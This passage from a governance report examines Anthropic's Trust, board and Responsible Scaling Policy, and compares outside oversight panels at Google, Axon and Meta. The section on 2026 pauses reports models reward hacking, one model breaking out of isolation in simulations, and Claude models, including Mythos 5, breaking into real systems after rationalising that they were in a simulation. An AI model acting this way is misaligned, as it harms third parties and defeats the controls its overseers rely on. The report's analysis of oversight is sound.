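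Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the Trust into its first investment documents in 2021. Under the 2023 design, the Trust's board seats would increase over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that it needed time to correct an untried design. But the gradual increase left the Trust weakest while Anthropic was taking on the investors and forming the habits that the Trust would later have to deal with.

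Anthropic never expected the Trust to intervene in daily business. It wanted the trustees to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully instead of trying to be first to market. The trustees cannot forbid a release. They can only replace some directors or urge the board to act. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

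The trustees can change the Trust and its powers by agreement with either Anthropic's board or the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also do so without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe", and the required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power.

### Trustees and directors

The first trustees were Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano. Matheny soon left because of a possible conflict of interest. Christiano left to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post from 2024, complained that Matheny and Christiano were the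 Trust's two experts on AI safety and that nobody had replaced them.

Later appointees brought more experience of government than of AI research. Richard Fontaine is a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former judge who has worked on law and international affairs. Shah was still the chair in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Such a body may be enough for choosing directors, which depends heavily on judging character, but it is less suited to the trustees' newer task of approving outside experts to review Anthropic's risk assessments.

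By early October 2026 the Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, it had filled three of those seats:

- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix
- Chris Liddell, a former White House official
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis

The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The chief executive could break ties, so as long as the Trust left its fourth seat empty, Dario Amodei would decide any vote that split its three directors from the other three.

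The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee has more distance from management than OpenAI's safety committee had when Altman sat on it. The report does not mention whether the committee can block a release.

### What the stock-market listing changed

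Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file before such a sale, it described five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
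| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders' new share reduces the influence of outside investors. A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An investment fund that wanted faster releases could buy every Class A share on the market and still be outvoted by the founders.

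The Trust's majority is less secure than it looks in the table. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors on its own and that the other stockholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control this committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts companies in which one holder controls the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's own voting power.

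If the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was hiding a serious danger and wanted the board to dismiss him, they would need four directors' votes, assuming a simple majority was enough. They could choose three directors who agreed with them, but they would have to persuade the seventh, whom they could not replace without the committee's consent. OpenAI's three outside directors likewise needed a fourth vote in 2023 and depended on Sutskever's. The rule also prevents the founders from choosing the seventh director alone, so this director would have the deciding vote in a dispute.

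The founders' power is temporary. Once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. Until then, the people it is supposed to check will often be able to resist it.

The listing also changed how much caution would cost Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, which a long pause would threaten. But it had $132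 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and raised about $79 billion more, so it could pay for several slow months.

Employees now have shares they can sell, some from the first day of trading. If the Trust forced a crisis, they would have a financial reason to side with management, as OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

### Can stockholders override the Trust?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details, including how large a majority this would take and who could vote. The post concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

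Anthropic's first answer is that an untried structure needs a failsafe. The trustees might prove incompetent or use their powers for their own purposes, and nobody outside the Trust could otherwise correct them. This is a reasonable argument for having a failsafe, but it does not explain why the terms had to be secret.

The company also said that Amazon and Google, its largest corporate investors, owned no voting shares and would not count toward the supermajority. Each had a stake worth more than $100 billion when Anthropic listed. However, excluding them from the count gives more weight to the remaining stockholders, including the founders.

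In October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let other stockholders override the Trust. The certificate allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent. The override provision therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not made public more than three years after creating the Trust.

Mowshowitz reads the filing later that month as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. On that reading, the structure protects the trustees well against outside investors but much less well against insiders, who are therefore the more likely source of a challenge. The founders would need the employees' agreement, which they might not get, since many employees joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But the founders might have the kind of loyalty that OpenAI's staff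 showed Altman.

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor cited by Head Topics, thinks the Trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety only up to a point. No public account describes the stockholders overriding the trustees, or the trustees removing a director whom management wanted to keep. The trustees may have had no reason to use their powers, or they may have avoided disputes they expected to lose.

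### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, describes the policy's central commitment as pausing development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

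This rule gave safety staff at Anthropic a strong position. The company had already promised to stop if the safeguards were missing, so they did not have to persuade an executive that a delay was worth the money. The rule also gave engineers a deadline, because they could not train the next model on time unless the safeguards were finished.

Anthropic still wrote the rule, decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and could change the text. It keeps a public log of these changes (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard for the third safety level so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and in the same month it first deployed models with that level of safeguards. The late testing was trivial,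 and Anthropic reported it voluntarily. The change to the security standard is more troubling because the company relaxed a requirement just as it was about to become binding.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new system as more flexible. Anthropic now publishes one set of measures that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and another that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow alone.

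Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition, makes recommendations for the industry and separately sets out Anthropic's own plans. The two differ most clearly for an AI system that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or double the overall pace of AI progress. The policy recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading government could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe, and that it also restrict its own insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, test its models' behavior systematically and publish the results. It could carry out this entire plan without meeting the standard it recommends.

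Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for safety work that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic grades its own progress, and in April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making a model secure, so these early successes are weak evidence that the goals are demanding.

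The other document is a Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. The August 2026 report was 186 pages long and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing their own goals in high-stakes settings, from very low to low.

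That report also disclosed that filters meant to stop a model from helping to make biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The disclosure counts in favor of the new reports, because Anthropic published a serious failure. It also weakens the case for the old policy, which was in force for most of those months and did not lead anyone to notice that a required safeguard was off.

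### Who approved the change

Under the earlier versions of the RSP, the board of directors had to approve changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees could object to the removal of the pause but could not veto it, although the directors they had elected could vote against it.

Anthropic had said it created the Trust for long-range decisions like this one. The company was deciding whether to keep a promise that might one day make it lose its place among the leading developers, and the Trust, which had no financial stake, had only an advisory role. A right to approve changes to the RSP would have suited the Trust's purpose without involving it in ordinary business.

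Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in April 2026, strengthened the trustees' position. They can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, and it must brief them regularly. These powers are useful because the trustees depend on management for information, but they do not let the trustees stop a model or further changes to the policy. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July.

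### The argument about pausing alone

Anthropic justified dropping the pledge by arguing that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one careful company stops while others continue with weak safeguards, then "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that stopped would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models and influence regulation. One executive told Time, in remarks Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

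The argument that a pause would make the world less safe holds only if the harm from the company's absence exceeds the risk that the pause removes. A lone pause could do little good without making the world less safe. In Gan's model, for example, one company's restraint still helps somewhat.

Suppose an inadequately protected Anthropic model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and rivals' models add 2 points. A pause would remove Anthropic's point, so it would do net harm only if the rivals' risk rose by more than half. Rivals could take Anthropic's customers and spend the revenue on faster training, but an increase of that size seems unlikely after a pause of a few months. It is more plausible after a pause of years, which the 2023 promise allowed because it set no time limit. The argument that a pause does net harm is also stronger for a company that contributes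 little of the total risk. If Anthropic's model added 0.2 points and its rivals' added 2.8, a rise of about 7% in the rivals' risk would offset the benefit of pausing.

Even then, as with OpenAI's clause about rivals, executives whose company gains from continuing must judge whether the rivals are less careful. If every developer considers itself the responsible one, none of them will stop.

Critics reply that a promise to pause fails when people need it if it gives way to competition. They argue that the pledge matters when pausing would mean losing ground to competitors, since a company hardly needs it when its safeguards are ready or everyone else is pausing too. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic's listing, saying that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic gave up the promise even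 though it acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while reckless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

In Anthropic's defense, an honest statement of what it will do is better than a promise it expects to break. Governments and the public might have relied on the 2023 pledge and done less to prepare their own laws. The company has also promised to follow some of its stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This promise resembles the common rule that works best in theory, but it depends on companies being able to check one another's safeguards.

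The critics have the better argument about internal oversight. Anthropic could have kept the pause as the default and required the Trust to approve any exception based on the claim that rivals were about to do worse. The company could still have responded to a reckless competitor, but people with no financial stake would have judged whether one existed. Instead, the policy lets managers pause whenever they think it appropriate, as version 3.1 states explicitly, but gives nobody the right to require a pause.

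### What Anthropic paused in 2026

Managers did use that freedom, in some cases before any public scandal. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview after it began finding ways to earn rewards without completing its tasks, a fault researchers call reward hacking. In April, the company froze all changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn) for about a month. It removed more than 10% of the environments until staff had fixed problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

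Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the freeze was necessary. Staff were producing new environments faster than the company could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what would happen. In simulations, it broke out of its isolated computer and attacked other systems. The company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

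In April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to feature work, and most had done so by early summer. This is better evidence of restraint than a pause after an accident, because no outsider demanded it. But it partly served the company's own interests, since customers and investors also lose if someone steals its models.

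The work overlooked the setting where the next failure occurred. Anthropic was testing the hacking ability of models on another organization's systems, with the models' usual safeguards switched off, and a configuration error left those systems connected to the internet. Claude models broke into real computer systems in three incidents. In one, Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a malicious software package would be an actual attack if its environment was real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated.

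The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's internal checks might eventually have found the April incident, but the company found it only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

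Anthropic then stopped outside tests of the hacking abilities of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of testing had resumed under new rules:

- Evaluators must by default isolate the model from the internet, and check this before every test.
- They must tell the model exactly which targets and actions are allowed.
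- A monitor must watch each test as it runs and end it if the model leaves its permitted area.

Most reinforcement learning had resumed as well. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better monitor. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic attributes the April security effort to its security team but does not say who ordered the summer pauses. Its account mentions neither the Trust nor a board vote. Managers run the tests and the training, so they most likely ordered the pauses. Nothing suggests that the RSP required them. In September Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehavior this serious, so a strict rule tied to those checks would not have triggered a pause in time.

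The pauses show that Anthropic will accept delays while its competitors keep working, despite what it says about pausing unilaterally. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle a longer delay. Anthropic stopped part of its training for weeks after a public failure left it few alternatives, and OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning that summer. Holding back a finished model for six months while OpenAI sold a similar one would cost far more.

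On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This goes further than the RSP, in which the company declines to make a commitment that would hold whatever its rivals do. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. If Amodei's promise and the RSP conflict, the RSP is the better guide, because employees can report violations of it through a formal procedure, while nobody has a comparable way to enforce a chief executive's speech.

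### The five questions

| | The Trust | The policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints it?** | The trustees choose new members in consultation with Anthropic, whose board chose the first five. | Executives apply the policy. The board approved changes to earlier versions after consulting the Trust. |
| **Who can remove it?** | Trustees serve one-year terms. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust without their consent, and the founders and employees may be able to do so together. | Anthropic can rewrite it, and removed its strictest promise in February 2026. |
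| **What is it told?** | Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly and notify them of certain major changes. They rely on the company for most of what they know. | Managers have full access to tests and training, but missed a break-in by one of their models for about three months. |
| **What can it stop?** | No release. It can replace three directors alone, and a fourth only with a committee's consent. | It no longer requires a pause. Managers may order one, and did so several times in 2026. |
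| **Who pays for it?** | The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust's share earns nothing. | Anthropic pays for the tests and employs the people who run them, many of whom own its shares. |

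## Outside panels at Google, Axon and Meta

Most of the people who review safety at OpenAI and Anthropic work for those companies or help direct them. Google, Axon and Meta each recruited a panel of outsiders. Google's panel could only advise, Axon's could also publish its advice, and Meta's can overrule the company, but only on individual posts.

### Google's council of 2019

Google published its AI Principles, ethical rules for its own work, in June 2018. According to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Google wrote them after thousands of employees petitioned against a military project, which the company then decided not to pursue. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to discuss hard cases under those rules. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker,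 2019) gives facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples.

Google chose eight members, including the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

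On 1 April a group of employees published a letter demanding James's removal. Business Insider reported that she had called transgender women "biological males". The employees argued that Google had valued closeness to power over the wellbeing of transgender people and immigrants, and that people from vulnerable groups should be at the center of such decisions. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) counted almost a thousand signatures that day, some from outside the company. A copy in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 Google employees. Acquisti had already left, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

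Google had picked every council member itself, so employees reasonably took each choice as a statement of what the company valued, even though Google could have replied that a council meant to "question our assumptions" needs members who disagree with its staff. Their interpretation would have been harder to defend if an outside body had chosen the members.

The council could not have stopped anything by itself. If Google had wanted to sell a face recognition service in late 2019 and all eight members had objected, nothing in the announcement would have obliged the company to wait for their advice, follow it or explain why it had not. With about three months between meetings, the service might have gone on sale before the council discussed it. Advice can still change executives' minds, and Walker said the members could help set the agenda. A panel like this can prevent mistakes a company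 would make out of ignorance, but it can do little about risks the company understands and expects to profit from.

Google's employees had no formal say either, yet within a year they helped end both a military project and an ethics council. Google needed its employees' work, as OpenAI needed its staff's in November 2023, but all it needed from the council was the council's good reputation.

### Axon's board and face recognition

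Axon makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018 to give advice, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). The report describes how the board works in far more detail than Microsoft ever gave about the DSB.

Axon picked the board's first members after consulting some of them. Those members suggested later ones, and the existing board approved them. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, to help cover the cost of staffing the board. Because of this staffing, the members' agendas and research did not come only from Axon.

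Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launch. Members signed confidentiality agreements that covered products in development but let them speak freely once a product was public. In 2019 they wrote that Axon had never refused them information, although they had once learned about a product only shortly before the meeting to discuss it.

Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join the board, some because of the confidentiality agreements. A coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union told the board in April 2018 that Axon should never offer real-time face recognition on body cameras.

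The board's own advice, in June 2019, was less absolute. It found that face recognition was not yet reliable enough, because the technology made more mistakes with women, young people and people of color, and a false match can lead police to stop or arrest the wrong person. The board told Axon not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*.

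This was a real success for an advisory panel, but Axon probably gave up little. The company had told the board that no staff were working on a face-matching product, and its camera batteries could not have lasted a whole shift of continuous scanning. The members also said they had persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon may have given up more in that case, because it had already built the tool.

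### The Taser drone

In 2021, Axon raised the idea of a police drone armed with a Taser, and some members of its ethics board had reservations, according to *Firm proposes Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings* (O'Brien and Balsamo, 2022). By spring 2022 the company was considering a small pilot program in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the members also specified the controls a responsible program would need and began a public report.

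On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a far broader plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, where AI-powered surveillance would help activate them. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram the attacker if the Taser failed. In its press release, *Axon Announces TASER Drone Development to Address Mass Shootings*, Axon admitted that most of the board had opposed the police version and asked the members to reconsider.

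Axon had therefore announced a different product from the one it had consulted the board about. Board chair Barry Friedman later said he had begged Axon chief executive Rick Smith not to go public without consulting the board, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

Nine of the twelve members resigned. They gave their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), dated 6 June. They accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but objected that it had bypassed its promise to consult them. They also said the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had been willing to test a Taser drone in some form.

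Axon suspended the project on 5 June, the day before the statement. By then one member had told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving (Dastin and Dave, 2022, *Axon halts Taser drone work*). Axon cited "feedback", which included three days of public criticism as well as the resignations. The digital rights group EFF, which had a staff member among the nine, thanked both the public and the board (EFF, 2022). The timing suggests that the resignations helped, but nobody can tell whether Axon would have backed down without them.

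### Why a panel can resign only once

A mass resignation hurts a company by taking away the credibility that the panel gave it. Axon could present its board of respected critics as a sign that it was careful, but after 6 June the same people were telling reporters that it was not. Outside members also keep their main jobs when they resign, so they can leave more easily than employees, such as the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024.

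Members who resign no longer see what the company is developing, and they have no further threat to make. The members most willing to object are also the most likely to leave, and the company chooses their replacements. In September 2022, Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website and that the new council had published none there. Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026), a press release from November, still calls the council independent.

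Threatening to resign may therefore achieve more than resigning. Axon had a reason to listen to its board while the members might still leave. But companies will ignore the threat if members never carry it out, so members have to decide which disputes are serious enough to resign over. The nine chose a good moment, because Axon's announcement had made the plan public. Had Axon kept developing the drone in private, the 2019 confidentiality terms, if they still applied, would have prevented the nine from explaining their objections in detail. Someone who resigns over an unreleased AI model could face the same difficulty.

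Axon had only paused its Taser drone project. By April 2023 it was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a longer-term possibility, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon told The Markup in 2023 that it had no Taser drone for sale.

The company later reversed its position on face recognition as well. In December 2025, about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people, AP reported. Staff reviewed possible matches at the station, so officers on the street did not see them. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and said the technology had become much more accurate, which may be true. The 2019 board had left open the possibility of reconsidering face recognition, but it had also asked for equal accuracy across races. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and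 camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people.

Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations. As chair, he could have requested them privately, and in 2019 the board had received everything it asked for. Alberta's privacy regulator said it had not approved the trial, while the police said they only had to submit an assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, had said earlier that ethical advice needs law as a "backstop", because a company can ignore advice when it wants to make money.

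### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta voluntarily gave its panel the power to make binding decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had proposed a "supreme court" for disputes over what people may post, and the company, then called Facebook, published the board's charter in September 2019. The board's decisions would bind even Zuckerberg, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019).

The board began work in 2020. A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post first appeals to the company and can then appeal to the board, which selects a few cases. Meta also refers difficult cases to the board. According to Dawn, the board's ruling on whether Meta should remove a post or leave it up is binding, but its advice on changing Meta's rules is not.

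Meta still makes the larger decisions, such as changes to its rules, which may affect billions of people, far more than a board ruling on one post. In January 2025 Zuckerberg ended the company's American fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The board could not reverse these changes, but in April it criticized Meta for acting "hastily".

How often Meta follows the board's advice depends on what one counts:

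- Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. This includes those whose feasibility Meta had only agreed to explore.
- Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* states that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300, without explaining what counts as implementation.
- An appendix by Meta on the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations by status. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, treated 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two.

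The appendix covers only one half-year, so its completion rate of 24% does not contradict the higher totals. It shows that Meta had completed 8 of 16 recommendations about transparency but only 6 of 43 about policy. Publishing more information may be quicker than changing a rule, or Meta may be less willing to change its rules.

The Oversight Board (2026) keeps its own count, based on what it can verify from published information, and its report for 2024 describes a rising trend. This count is a better check than Meta's because Meta is not grading itself. Some changes were substantial. For example, Meta ended what was in effect a blanket ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals.

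Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust that is separate from the company's own budget. In 2024, Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026, it added $13 million to secure the board's work through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. That is less than half the earlier yearly minimum, so the board will probably have to use savings or spend less. Social Media Today relayed a report that Meta had considered ending its support.

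A trust keeps a company from cutting off a panel's money right after an unwelcome ruling, but it cannot make the company renew the funding. Members who want the board to survive beyond 2028 therefore have some reason not to antagonize Meta, though they still criticize it. In October 2026 the board condemned Meta for removing posts about the anti-Trump "No Kings" movement and an election in Brazil, removals that Meta blamed on technical faults (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

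The Oversight Board reviews Meta's content decisions, not its AI model releases. Writers on AI governance, including scholars who design ethics boards for AI companies, still cite it because it combines outside members, separately held funds, published reasoning and the power to overrule management. Meta also promotes the board as a model for others. Turner (2026), writing for Meta, which funds the board, calls it "industry-leading" in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

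Copying the design for model releases would be difficult. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a major model can be very expensive. A ruling on a post can come weeks late and still correct the mistake, but a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Board members can also read a disputed post themselves, but they would need expensive tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. Meta has accepted binding rulings for six years, which is therefore good evidence that a company will give up control over small decisions, but weak evidence that it would do so over a major launch.

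### The five questions

Of the three panels, only Meta's had funding set aside for several years, and only Meta's could make decisions that bound the company. Meta gave it that power over decisions that each cost the company very little.

| | Google's council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints it?** | Google chose all eight members. | Axon chose the first members, who suggested others for the board to approve. | Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the first members. The board now has a large say in choosing new ones. |
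| **Who can remove its members?** | Google ended the whole council after nine days. | Axon's published principles did not protect members from dismissal. Nine left by choice. | The trustees can remove members for misconduct, but not for their rulings. |
| **What is it told?** | It never met, so it had no chance to review anything. | It had good access to products in development, but heard of the schools plan too late to review it. | Meta gives it information about individual cases and answers its questions. |
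| **What can it stop?** | Nothing. | Nothing by vote. Its advice held back face recognition for six years, and its members' resignations helped to suspend the drone. | The removal or continued display of a particular post, but not a policy or a model release. |
| **Who pays for it?** | Google announced no separate budget. | Axon paid members up to $15,000 a year and contributed to staff costs. | Meta pays through a trust, with funding through 2028. |

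## The dispute over whether internal oversight can be made trustworthy

Meta gave its Oversight Board binding power over decisions that cost the company almost nothing. Former directors and legal scholars disagree about whether any internal safety body could be designed to have binding power over an expensive decision, such as holding back a flagship model for six months. Some want the law to govern such decisions instead. Others think that companies designed their boards badly, or that governments would do no better. The companies' published rules and the history of the chemical and nuclear industries provide some evidence on who is right.

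### Two former directors and their successors

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure could be a model for other companies. Six months after losing their seats, they wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024) that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They asked governments to start developing regulations at once.

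They write that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, where a charity was in control and the directors' job was to uphold its mission. A weaker body at an ordinary company should then do worse. But OpenAI's board was strong mainly on paper. Its directors depended on the chief executive for information, and the staff were about to sell shares when the directors fired him. A company could change both conditions without a new law. A single failure is also little evidence of how often such boards would fail. The argument does mean that anyone who proposes a new internal body should explain what it would have that OpenAI's board lacked.

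Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in The Economist within days. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reported that they cited the WilmerHale review and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of almost daily contact. They also wrote that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for more than eight months before ChatGPT launched.

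Neither point answers the former directors very well. A chief executive who has just survived a dismissal over his candor has a strong reason to be open with the new board, so his openness with it is weak evidence of how he treated the old one. The age of ChatGPT's model is relevant to whether the launch was dangerous, but Toner had complained that nobody told the directors about the launch.

Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation and did not defend self-governance as a substitute for law, so the two sides disagreed mostly about Altman. But supporting effective regulation in general is easier than supporting a specific bill. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, reports that when California's legislature considered a bill on frontier models that year, OpenAI and others argued for self-regulation or for waiting for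 Congress. The governor vetoed the bill, partly on those grounds.

### Why directors drift toward profit

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, gave a more general explanation in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), borrowing the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They use it for companies' tendency to abandon social commitments under market pressure, even when many shareholders share those commitments.

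Suppose a bidder offers shareholders $10 more per share than the market price and plans to recover the money by cutting a company's safety work. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm from those cuts, but her decision has only a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome, so refusing to sell is worth only five cents to her. She sells, and so do thousands of others who feel the same way. Directors who want to avoid such a takeover cut the safety work themselves before a bidder can.

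Hart and Zingales had public companies in mind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of a company and are hard to replace. An employee who receives only a salary usually prefers a stable employer, because she loses her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. Shares weaken that preference by giving her part of the gains. Startups pay in shares because they lack cash, so they create this problem when they hire the people they need most.

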